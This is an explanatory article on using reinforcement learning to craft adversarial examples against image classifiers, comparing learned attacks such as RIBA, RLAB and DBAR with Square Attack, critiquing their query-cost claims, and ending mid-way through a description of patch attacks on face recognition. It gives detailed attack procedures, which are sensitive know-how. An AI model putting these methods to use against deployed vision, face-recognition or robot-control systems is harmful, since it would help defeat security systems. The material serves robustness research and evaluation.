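# Generating adversarial examples with reinforcement learning, and why the results are hard to evaluate

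## What does it mean to treat an attack as a sequence of decisions?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had correctly labelled the picture a horse now labels it a frog. The problem is older than modern neural networks. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists work from 2004 on evading the linear classifiers in spam filters. The name "adversarial example" came later, from research on deep networks in the 2010s.

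Most methods for making adversarial examples treat each input as a separate optimisation problem. Some researchers instead use reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through trial and reward. The agent makes its alterations one after another, for example by changing pixels, placing patches on an image, adding nodes to a graph, or writing prompts for a language model. It is hard to tell whether the learning gives a better attack than a good hand-designed search, and much of the difficulty comes from how researchers set up the attack.

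### The attacker's goal

Call the model under attack the victim model, and write it as $f$. It takes an image $x$, a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. If $y$ is the true class, then an adversarial example, as Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, define it, is an image $\hat x$ with

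$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat x) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat x - x\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad \hat x \in [0,1]^d.$$

The first condition requires the prediction to be wrong, and the last keeps $\hat x$ a valid image. The middle one, the perturbation budget, limits how much the attacker may alter the image. With $p=\infty$ it caps the change to any single pixel value, so a common setting, $\epsilon = 0.05$, allows a shift of about 13 brightness levels out of 255. With $p=2$ it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot. This is the untargeted version of the problem, in which any wrong class counts as success. In a targeted attack, the victim model has to output one particular wrong class.

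Attackers usually pursue one of two goals, which Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agents*, call Max Loss and Min Norm. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for a loss that grows as the model's prediction gets worse (cross-entropy, for instance, the negative log of the probability on the true class). Then

$$\text{Max Loss:}\quad \max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

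$$\text{Min Norm:}\quad \min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to } \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

Under Max Loss, the budget is fixed, and the natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack fools the victim model within that budget. Under Min Norm, the measure is the size of the perturbation. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave most Min Norm attacks out of their comparison because they need many more queries to the victim model. Some attacks don't use norms. PatchAttack, for example, replaces a region of the image with a patch, so its budget is an area.

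### Access, and why queries are scarce

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters. That makes the attack fairly easy, at least against an undefended model, because the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and step along it, clipping the perturbation to the budget after each step.

A black-box attacker can only send queries to the victim model, where one query is one input sent and the output received. The output is the class probabilities under score-based ("soft-label") access, and only the predicted class under decision-based ("hard-label") access. If a small change to the input lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.88, a score-based attacker learns that the change helped, but a decision-based attacker can't tell, because the label is still "horse".

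Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many queries such attacks need. Their score-based attack cannot compute the gradient, so it estimates it by adding random noise to the image many times, querying each noisy copy, and averaging the noise patterns, each weighted by the score it produced. Against a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, the attack took a median of 11,550 queries to reach a randomly chosen target class within $\epsilon = 0.05$. When the classifier returned only labels, the median rose to 2.7 million queries and the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90%.

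Queries cost money and take time, and commercial services limit their rate. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that charged $2.40 per thousand predictions, so the median label-only attack would have cost around $6,500 for one image. An attacker who sends many odd-looking inputs also risks detection. Researchers therefore set a query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Research on image attacks usually uses a budget of 10,000.

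Attacks need far fewer queries than they did in 2018. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) cites a decision-based attack that needs 500 or fewer, and NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, though it still names reducing queries as the main challenge in black-box settings. Some of the drop may reflect easier tasks, since a targeted attack is strictly harder than an untargeted one.

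The attacker can also train a surrogate model, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting adversarial example on the victim model. This often works, though less reliably for targeted attacks.

### A small image attack as a Markov decision process

To use reinforcement learning, an attacker has to describe the attack as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The Max Loss attack of Domico and colleagues is a short example. Its images come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures, each with $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ pixel values.

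The state at step $t$ is $s_t = (x_t, y, f(x_t))$: the current image, its true label, and the victim model's class probabilities for it. An action picks five of the 3,072 values and a change for each, of at most 0.05 in size. The transition applies those changes, shrinks the total perturbation back inside the budget if it has grown too large, and sends the resulting candidate to the victim model as one query. If the probability of the true class has gone down, the candidate becomes the next image $x_{t+1}$; otherwise the image stays as it was. The reward is the drop in log probability,

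$$r_t = \log f_y(x_t) - \log f_y(x_{t+1}).$$

An episode is one complete run from a clean image. It ends when the victim model's prediction changes or the agent reaches a maximum number of steps.

Suppose the classifier assigns the clean image a probability of 0.90 of being a horse. The first action lowers this to 0.80, for a reward of $\log(0.90/0.80) \approx 0.12$. The second would raise it to 0.85, so the environment discards the change and gives zero reward, but the query still counts. The third lowers it to 0.40, for a reward of about 0.69, and the episode ends because "deer" is now the most likely class at 0.45.

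The rewards sum to $\log(0.90/0.40) \approx 0.81$, which depends only on the starting and final probabilities because the intermediate terms cancel. The plain sum therefore doesn't reward the agent for taking fewer steps. The failed second step also leaves the state exactly as it was, so a deterministic policy would propose the same bad change forever. The policy needs some randomness to avoid this.

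The usual way to encourage an agent to finish in fewer steps is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises the return, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, in which later rewards count for less. The incentive is weak at $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Domico and colleagues use. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that a reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

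### How the agent learns

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. An attack policy is one learned by reinforcement learning that chooses the next alteration. Several families of algorithms can learn an attack policy.

Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate of $Q(s_t, a_t)$ a little towards $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. The policy is to pick the action with the highest estimate. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) credits the method to Watkins and Dayan in 1992. Q-learning suits problems with few possible actions. An attack that changes five of 3,072 pixel values at a time, each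 by its own amount, has too many to list and compare in practice.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of scoring each possible action. The policy is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, and *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the search as directed by the gradient of performance with respect to those parameters. Actions that led to high returns become more probable. The attacker can always compute this gradient because it belongs to the attacker's own network. The method doesn't use the victim model's gradient, so it works with black-box access.

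Returns vary a lot from one episode to the next, so plain policy gradients are noisy. Actor-critic methods train the policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates the expected return. The actor learns from the critic's estimates as well as from raw returns, which usually makes learning more stable and efficient, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Domico and colleagues use to train their agents, is an actor-critic method.

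A contextual bandit is a decision problem with only one step. The agent observes a situation, acts once and receives a reward, and its action does not affect the next situation. Murphy gives the example of an advertising system that picks an advert for the web page someone is reading. An attack that produces its whole perturbation in one action is also a contextual bandit. It involves no sequence of decisions, though a paper may well call it reinforcement learning and formulate it as a Markov decision process, of which it is a degenerate case.

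### Two ways to spend queries

The term "reinforcement learning attack" covers two different kinds of attack. A per-input attack starts from scratch on every input, even if it trains an agent each time. With a pretrained attack policy, the attacker trains the policy on many inputs beforehand and then applies it to new ones.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes a per-input attack called RIBA. It creates a new actor and critic for each image and discards them afterwards. The actor is a normal distribution over perturbations, with a learned mean and spread for every pixel value. After five initial random perturbations, RIBA draws one from the actor, applies it to the original image and queries the victim model. If the prediction is wrong, RIBA stops. Otherwise it stores the perturbation with its reward,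 updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times on the stored pairs, and draws again.

Each episode of RIBA lasts one step, because the attack always returns to the original image. Krone and colleagues also removed the state from both networks, since a single image has only one state. By Murphy's definitions, that leaves an ordinary bandit problem with no context. RIBA does learn, but only about one image, and it could equally be described as an optimiser that uses techniques from reinforcement learning, which fits the word "inspired" in its name.

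Domico and colleagues pretrain their agents on one set of images, then attack others with the policy fixed. RIBA makes all its queries while attacking a given image. A pretrained policy needs many queries before the first real attack and fewer for each image after that, so the number of queries per image is a poor measure of the total unless it includes training. An attacker might make the training queries less noticeable by spreading them over a long period, or avoid sending them to the victim model by training against a surrogate, as Domico and colleagues suggest.

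The two groups disagree about which kind is the proper use of reinforcement learning. Krone and colleagues argue that a black-box attack normally aims to perturb each input independently with as few queries as possible, and that pretraining departs from that aim. Domico and colleagues think that earlier work which optimised one input at a time understated what reinforcement learning can do. Both positions are reasonable, and they are about different attackers.

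### Random search, the method to beat

The main rival to all this is an engineered heuristic, a hand-designed attack rule that learns nothing across inputs. The standard one is random search, which goes back to Rastrigin in 1963: make a random change, keep it if things improved, repeat. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is random search with well-chosen changes. It needs score-based access. The quantity it tries to lower is the margin

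$$L = f_y(\hat x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(\hat x),$$

the lead of the true class over its closest competitor. Once the margin is negative, the attack has succeeded. (This is Max Loss with the sign turned round.) For the $p=\infty$ budget the procedure goes as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting each colour channel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, and query the result.
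2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random, add it to every pixel in the square, and clip the result back into the budget and the valid range.
3. Query the new image.
4. If the margin has shrunk, keep the square. If not, discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, until the prediction changes or the queries run out.

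A change of $2\epsilon$ moves a pixel value from one edge of the budget to the other, from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$. Every value therefore stays at the limit throughout the attack, except in pixels close to pure black or white, so the attack uses nearly all of the budget. The first squares cover 5% of the image, and with 10,000 queries available, that share halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

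These details account for most of the attack's efficiency. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared versions of their method with parts swapped out, using 1,000 ImageNet images and a convolutional network called ResNet-50. Every version eventually fooled the model on every image, but changing scattered pixels with independent random signs took 401 queries on average, while changing squares of one colour took 73. The starting stripes also matter. Against another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images.

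This works for two reasons. Convolutional networks slide small square filters across the image, and Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of altered pixels, a square contains the most complete filter positions. They also found that these networks are especially sensitive to thin stripes. So although Square Attack learns nothing from one image to the next, its designers built knowledge of convolutional networks into its rule. That knowledge may not carry over to other architectures. Against a vision transformer, Krone and colleagues measured a median of 102 queries for Square Attack and 79 for RIBA, and they attribute Square Attack's higher median to its stripes. Square Attack still needed fewer queries on average, 204 against 311.

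In both Square Attack and the Markov decision process above, the attacker proposes a change, uses one query, and keeps the change only if it helped. Domico and colleagues built that rule into the environment, so their agent doesn't have to learn it. The agent learns which change to propose given the current image, whereas Square Attack picks a position at random and takes the size of the square from a schedule. Comparing the two directly isn't a clean test of learning, because their search spaces, the sets of changes each attack can propose, are different. The agent alters five separate values at a time, while Square Attack alters whole squares.

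### Why use reinforcement learning at all?

Krone and colleagues used reinforcement learning because it can optimise a perturbation when the attacker cannot compute the victim model's gradients. Random search doesn't need gradients either, so this advantage is not unique to reinforcement learning.

The case for reinforcement learning is somewhat stronger when the choices are discrete. Pixel values vary continuously, but an attacker has to choose words when attacking text, and which nodes to connect when attacking a graph. NIST lists the discreteness of text among the main challenges for adversarial examples in language. An attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps from one word to another, but a policy can output a probability for each option. Random search can also pick from a list, but a policy should do better when the list is long and most of the options are useless, provided it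 can learn which ones are useful.

RIBA reuses its experience within a single image by training many times on the answer to each query. The benefit is modest. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, raising the number of actor updates per query from 20 to 120 reduced the average number of queries from 120 to 107. Reusing experience across images is more ambitious and requires a pretrained policy. Domico and colleagues describe most existing attacks as stateless, meaning that the thousandth image takes as much effort as the first. They have in mind someone who attacks the same face-recognition system repeatedly and gets better at it. Krone and colleagues picture an attacker who cares about a handful of particular images, and for whom a long training phase would be mostly wasted.

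## How do learned policies change the pixels of an image?

An agent that changes the pixels of an image has a very large choice of actions. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels on a side, has 784 values to change, and a colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072. The continuous-control problems on which researchers usually test reinforcement learning rarely have more than about 20 values to control. Attack methods that use reinforcement learning therefore have to simplify the choice, and they differ mainly in how they do it.

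### The first attempts

In *AutoAttacker* (2019), Tsingenopoulos, Preuveneers and Joosen trained an agent to alter all 784 pixel values of an image together at each step. The agent attacked a digit classifier that was 99.2% accurate. It based each change on features of the image, the target class and the victim model's output. The aim was for the agent to apply what it learned about the victim model on one image to the next.

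The results were poor. The agent had up to 100 steps per image to make the classifier output one particular wrong digit. It succeeded on 6% of images when each value could change by at most 0.3, and on 44% when the limit was 0.4. When any wrong digit counted as success, it fooled the classifier on 73.4% of images at the 0.4 limit. A genetic algorithm that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite for comparison succeeded on every targeted image at the 0.3 limit, though it took 996 queries on average. Some of the agent's targeted successes may not be due to the policy, because the random noise added for exploration pointed from the original image towards a real picture of the target digit.

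Tsingenopoulos and colleagues called these results preliminary and described how training went wrong. If the actor's proposals are too similar, the critic can't distinguish them well, and its estimates become nearly the same for all of them. The actor then gets no useful signal for improving and keeps producing similar proposals.

A decision-based attack has a further problem, since the attacker sees only labels and can't reward the agent for lowering a probability. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*, based the reward on the size of the perturbation instead. Their agent, DBAR, is a normal distribution from which the attacker draws a perturbation $\eta$ for the whole image. The reward is

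$$r(x,\eta) = \begin{cases} +1/\|\eta\|_\infty & \text{if the predicted class changes,} \\ -1/\|\eta\|_\infty & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives a reward of 10 if a perturbation of size 0.10 fools the victim model and −10 if it fails. At size 0.05, the rewards are 20 and −20. The agent therefore gains by using smaller perturbations when it is succeeding and larger ones when it is failing.

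DBAR comes in a per-input version and a pretrained one. Huang and colleagues compared the per-input version with Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, two hand-designed attacks that also use only the victim model's predicted labels. Such attacks usually start from a heavily altered image that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original. With up to 20,000 queries and no pixel value changed by more than 0.04, DBAR fooled a VGG-11 network on 84% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78% for HopSkipJump and 71% for Boundary Attack. On STL-10, another set of photographs, HopSkipJump succeeded on 90% of images and DBAR on 78%. Huang and colleagues think DBAR had trouble finding a first image that fooled the model there.

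The pretrained version needs no queries after training, because the network outputs a distribution of perturbations for any image it receives. After 60 rounds of training, it succeeded about 50% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes. The success rate then fell slightly with further training, because the agent was increasing its reward by making the perturbations smaller, which fooled the classifier less often. Huang and colleagues suggest giving successful attacks more weight in the reward.

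### RLAB and the choice of a single number

*Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLAB. This method divides the image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels and measures how much adding a little Gaussian noise to each patch would lower the probability of the true class. It also measures the effect of removing noise that it added earlier. RLAB uses these measurements to make two ranked lists of patches, rather than having its agent choose pixels.

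The agent then picks a number $N$ from 1 to 8. RLAB adds noise to the top $N+1$ patches on the first list and removes it from the top $N$ on the second. The reward is the shift in probability from the true class to the others, divided by the change in the perturbation's Euclidean length. With so few actions, RLAB can use a neural-network version of Q-learning. Sarkar and colleagues compare the attack to a board game in which the player can take back earlier moves, and so has less need to search many moves ahead.

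On ImageNet, RLAB fooled a ResNet-50 on every test image with a mean of 169 queries, while Sarkar and colleagues list 401 for Square Attack. Against VGG-16, RLAB needed 98 queries on average and Square Attack 142, but CG-Attack, also in their comparison, needed 77 and succeeded 99.4% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to targeted attacks and other distortions, such as blur and changes in brightness. They report means of both 178 and 166 queries for what appears to be the same attack on ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise.

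I would be wary of all these query figures if the reader takes them as the full cost.

An ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide contains 12,544 of these patches, and RLAB measures all of them at every step. An attacker with black-box access would normally need one query to measure how each patch affects the output, so a total of 169 queries can hardly include these measurements. Sarkar and colleagues call the measurements inexpensive because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. That saves time for someone testing their own model, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries an attacker has to pay for.

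### A policy trained on thousands of images

Domico and colleagues give their agent more freedom than RLAB does, but less than AutoAttacker does. At each step, the agent chooses five pixel values and changes each by up to 0.05. Its policy uses EfficientNet, a convolutional network, to turn the image into features, and a few ordinary layers then turn those features into a probability distribution over actions. The critic shares the EfficientNet part.

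They trained one kind of agent for each of the attacker's two goals. To write down the rules, let $x_0$ be the original image, $x_t$ the current one, $a_t$ the change the agent proposes and $x'_t$ the candidate that results. Two quantities describe what the candidate achieves:

$$g_t = \log f_y(x_t) - \log f_y(x'_t), \qquad h_t = \|x_t - x_0\|_2 - \|x'_t - x_0\|_2.$$

The first is positive if the candidate lowers the probability of the true class. The second is positive if the candidate is closer to the original image than the current image is. The second is usually negative early on, when most changes add distortion.

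For RL Max Loss, the attack already described as a Markov decision process, the rule is

$$x'_t = x_0 + \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon(x_t + a_t - x_0), \qquad x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x'_t & \text{if } g_t > 0, \\ x_t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad r_t = \max(g_t, 0).$$

$\mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon$ shrinks the perturbation if its Euclidean length exceeds $\epsilon$, which Domico and colleagues set to 0.3, a tight limit. A step that changes five values by 0.05 each has a length of 0.11, so about seven such steps on different values reach the limit. After that, each new change fits only because the projection shrinks the older ones. Successful attacks took around 300 queries on average and ended with perturbations close to the limit, so for much of an attack the agent is probably replacing old changes with new ones.

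RL Min Norm has no fixed budget. The candidate is simply $x'_t = x_t + a_t$, and distortion has a price $c$:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x'_t & \text{if } g_t + c\,h_t > 0, \\ x_t & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad r_t = \max(g_t + c\,h_t,\, 0).$$

Domico and colleagues give the reward in this form in their analysis of $c$, but where they first define it, $c$ multiplies the change in log probability instead. The first definition is probably a mistake in the write-up. Suppose an action lowers the probability of the true class from 0.90 to 0.80, so that $g_t \approx 0.12$, and lengthens the perturbation by 0.05. With $c = 0.01$, the value they used on CIFAR-10, the version above gives a reward of about 0.12. The other version gives about −0.05, which would punish the agent for a step that the environment has just accepted. They also found that a higher $c$ produced less distortion and fewer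 successes, as one would expect if $c$ sets the penalty for distortion.

### What training changed

Domico and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from street photographs. They split each dataset's test images in half, trained the agents on one half and kept the other for the final comparison. The victim models were two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They trained each agent for 1,200 PPO updates and ran the whole procedure three times with different random seeds.

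Over training, the success rate of RL Max Loss rose by an average of 8.7% against ViT-B/16, 9.3% against ResNet-50 and 13.2% against VGG-16. The gains for RL Min Norm were 5.1%, 5.6% and 9.7%. RL Max Loss also came to need fewer queries per successful attack, by up to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and up to 16.9% on SVHN. RL Min Norm needed fewer queries only against VGG-16, by 6.6%. Domico and colleagues attribute the gap between the two agents to the distortion budget, which the environment enforces for RL Max Loss, whereas RL Min Norm has to learn from its rewards how much distortion to accept.

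At the end of training, RL Max Loss fooled VGG-16 on 64% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 59% of the SVHN ones. The 13.2% gain, whether relative or in percentage points, implies that the agent succeeded about half the time before it had learned anything. An untrained policy proposes changes more or less at random, but the environment keeps only the helpful ones, so the result is already a form of random search.

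### The comparison on unseen images

Domico and colleagues then compared the trained agents with Square Attack, HopSkipJump and Bandits on the held-out images. Bandits uses queries to estimate the victim model's gradient. It needs fewer queries because it reuses estimates from earlier steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by the mean number of queries in successful attacks.

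| Dataset and victim model | RL Max Loss | RL Min Norm | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 59% / 315 | 62% / 155 | 53% / 335 | 31% / 681 | 44% / 635 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 64% / 259 | 55% / 103 | 61% / 350 | 36% / 637 | 47% / 662 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 28% / 332 | 17% / 148 | 31% / 344 | 13% / 904 | 8% / 516 |
| SVHN, ResNet-50 | 45% / 285 | 53% / 249 | 48% / 263 | 30% / 705 | 39% / 556 |
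| SVHN, VGG-16 | 60% / 255 | 65% / 186 | 48% / 273 | 38% / 639 | 46% / 537 |
| SVHN, ViT-B/16 | 32% / 344 | 18% / 192 | 29% / 262 | 12% / 923 | 14% / 589 |

HopSkipJump performs much worse than the agents, but it receives only labels while they receive probabilities, so the comparison is of little use in judging the learning. Square Attack comes much closer. RL Max Loss has a higher success rate than Square Attack in four of the six rows and a lower one in two, against ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on SVHN. Its average lead is three percentage points, mostly because of VGG-16 on SVHN. Against ViT-B/16 on SVHN, it succeeds slightly more often but needs 344 queries, compared with 262 for Square Attack.

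RL Min Norm has the best single result, a 65% success rate compared with 48% for Square Attack, with about a third fewer queries. The paper's headline figure of 17% more success comes from this result. RL Min Norm also has the worst losses, falling 14 points behind Square Attack on CIFAR-10 and 11 on SVHN when attacking ViT-B/16. It also does worse than Square Attack against VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. In each of its three wins, its perturbations were longer on average than Square Attack's.

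The claim that the policies work on new images is better supported. For every agent, the success rate on the held-out half is within four points of the rate on the training half, and sometimes higher, so the agents haven't just memorised changes that work on particular pictures. But both halves come from the same dataset, and each agent was tested against the same victim model it trained against.

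### A new agent for every image

Krone and colleagues think earlier attacks were inefficient because they used general-purpose algorithms and ignored what is special about the problem. RIBA, their per-input attack, adapts an algorithm called soft actor-critic and removes whatever a single image doesn't need. Like AutoAttacker, it alters every value of a CIFAR-10 image at once. The actor draws a list of 3,072 numbers, $\delta$, and the attack applies them as

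$$p(x,\delta) = \mathrm{clip}(x + \epsilon \tanh \delta,\; 0,\; 1).$$

The function $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so multiplying its output by the budget $\epsilon$ ensures that no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$, whatever the agent outputs. Clipping keeps the image valid.

The reward compares the true class $y$ with its closest competitor:

$$r = \max_{k \neq y} \log f_k(p(x,\delta)) - \log f_y(p(x,\delta)).$$

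The reward becomes positive when the attack succeeds. It is Square Attack's margin with the sign reversed and the probabilities replaced by their logarithms. The logarithms matter a great deal when the victim model is confident. Suppose a perturbation lowers "horse" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raises "deer" from 0.05 to 0.07. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks by only 0.04, but the reward rises by 0.36. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, removing the logarithms raised the mean number of queries from 107 to 579.

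In ordinary soft actor-critic, the policy is a network that turns a state into the mean and spread of an action distribution. Krone and colleagues removed the state, so they replaced the network with two lists of numbers, the means $\mu$ and the spreads $\sigma$. The critic $Q$ takes only the perturbation as input and has a single hidden layer of six units. Because each episode is one step long, the critic only has to predict the immediate reward.

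Training minimises two losses:

$$J_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(\delta) - r)^2\big], \qquad J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \pi(\delta) - Q(\delta)\big], \quad \delta = \mu + \sigma\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise. The first makes the critic's predictions match the rewards on record. In the second, the actor shifts its means and spreads towards perturbations that the critic rates highly, while the term with $\alpha$ keeps it from becoming too predictable. The many updates between queries need no queries of their own, because the actor trains against the critic and not against the victim model. Raising the number of actor updates from 120 to 160 didn't help. The mean was then 108 queries, and Krone and colleagues explain that the actor is then learning from increasingly outdated information.

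The amount of randomness mattered more. Soft actor-critic adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the actor's entropy, a measure of its randomness, near a target. The target is usually minus the number of action dimensions, here −3,072. Raising the target to −3 cut the mean number of queries from 306 to 107. If every pixel value had the same spread, the standard deviation would be about 0.09 at the usual target and about 0.24 at the new one, so raising the target makes the actor explore considerably more.

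### Where RIBA wins and loses

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack and with SimBA, a simpler random search that adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The cells give the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries in successful attacks.

| Dataset and victim model | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
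| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.81% / 233 / 116 | 100% / 147 / 67 | 100% / 107 / 50 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 84.8% / 1,567 / 1,021 | 99.6% / 221 / 31 | 99.2% / 239 / 66 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% / 1,154 / 690 | 99.9% / 204 / 102 | 100% / 311 / 79 |

RIBA clearly beat Square Attack on CIFAR-10, needing 27% fewer queries on average over all 9,498 test images that the victim model had classified correctly, although its designers had tuned it on the same dataset and model. Its perfect success rate doesn't show that it is stronger than the agents of Domico and colleagues, because it was allowed to make much larger changes. RIBA could change every value in an image by up to 8/255, which allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, nearly six times their limit of 0.3.

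On ImageNet, Square Attack needed fewer queries on average against both models. Its advantage against Inception-v3, a convolutional network, comes from the easy images, because the opening stripes fool the model on many of them within a few queries. On the most difficult 5% of images, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. Krone and colleagues conclude that RIBA is the better method for difficult images.

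On ViT-B/16, by contrast, RIBA has a lower median than Square Attack but a mean that is 107 queries higher, so its slowest attacks must take much longer than Square Attack's. The difference in success rates doesn't explain the higher mean, because RIBA fooled only about one more image out of 1,000, and one image with a limit of 10,000 queries can add at most 10 to the mean. RIBA's advantage on difficult images may therefore be specific to Inception-v3.

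Krone and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples. RIBA fooled it on 18 of 100 images. Projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack, fooled it on the same number with 10,000 steps and access to the gradient. The comparison is rough because there were so few images, but it suggests that RIBA's limited access to the model was not the main thing keeping it from fooling the model more often.

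RIBA can also send several proposals at once, because they all start from the original image. Sending eight at a time reduced calls to the victim model from 107 to 24 but raised the total number of queries to roughly 190. This suits an attacker who is short of time or pays a fixed price per call, but not one who pays per image.

### What the networks learn that random search doesn't

Square Attack keeps no record of the squares it discards, so it could try much the same square again later. RIBA's critic learns from failed perturbations. A perturbation that gave a slightly worse result is evidence about which values to push in the opposite direction, and the size of the reward shows how strong the effect was.

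With six hidden units, the critic can only crudely model how the victim responds to changes in one image. It is still useful because the attacker owns it and can compute its gradient. In effect, RIBA builds a small surrogate of the victim during the attack and follows the surrogate's gradient. This would explain its slow start against Inception-v3. After five random perturbations, the critic has learned very little, while Square Attack begins with stripes that its designers already knew to work on convolutional networks.

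The critic of Domico and colleagues, by contrast, only helps to train the policy, and the attacker can discard it afterwards. Everything the agent has learned about attacking images is in the policy, which uses each image to choose values and changes, whereas Square Attack has no learned policy.

It is less clear what the policy has learned. It may recognise features of a particular image that the victim model relies on, or it may have learned something much simpler, such as a preference for pixels near the centre, where the object usually is. Either would raise the success rate during training and carry over to unseen images from the same dataset. But a person could add a fixed preference for the centre to a random search with one line of code, without training an agent.

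## How does an agent attack an image by placing patches on it?

In a patch attack, the agent replaces only a small region of the image. It has far fewer values to choose than in an attack on individual pixels, because placing a rectangle takes only four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners.

Let $M$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and let $z$ be whatever the attacker puts there. The altered image is

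$$\hat x = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot z,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The attacker can choose any valid $z$, so a black pixel may become white. The perturbation budget limits only the area of $M$, often to a few percent of the image. Norms are of little use as a limit here. On a colour photograph 224 pixels wide, a patch that covers 3% of the picture and changes every value there by 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 34. Changing every value in the whole photograph by 0.05 gives about 19.

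*Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes a white-box patch attack that trains one patch by gradient descent on many images, moving, scaling and rotating it at random so that it works in many positions. An attacker can print such a patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) cites stickers that made a classifier label stop signs as speed limit signs. Early attacks often put the patch in a fixed corner or on the centre of the object, with little regard for how its position affected the result.

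A patch's position can matter a great deal. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tested five models that control robots, moving the same patch around the scene. One of them, Cosmos Policy, completed 77% to 88% of its tasks when the patch lay at one of three fixed spots on the table, but 41% when the patch's position was tied to an object. An attacker can tie a patch to an object without learning anything, so a learned policy has to find better positions than simple rules like this one do.

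### Covering a face with grey rectangles

Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, wanted to know which ordinary disturbances confuse an image classifier. In one experiment they covered parts of face photographs with three plain rectangles and looked for placements that made a face-recognition model name the wrong person. Twelve numbers, written together as $\theta$, describe the three rectangles. Each placement has a weight

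$$w(\theta) = \big(1 - f_y(x_\theta)\big)\, e^{-A(\theta)/\sigma^2},$$

where $x_\theta$ is the covered photograph, $A(\theta)$ is the number of covered pixels and $\sigma$ sets how much covering them costs. The weight is high when the model doubts the correct identity and the rectangles are small.

To find placements with high weights, Fawzi and Frossard used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that works as follows.

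1. Start with three random rectangles.
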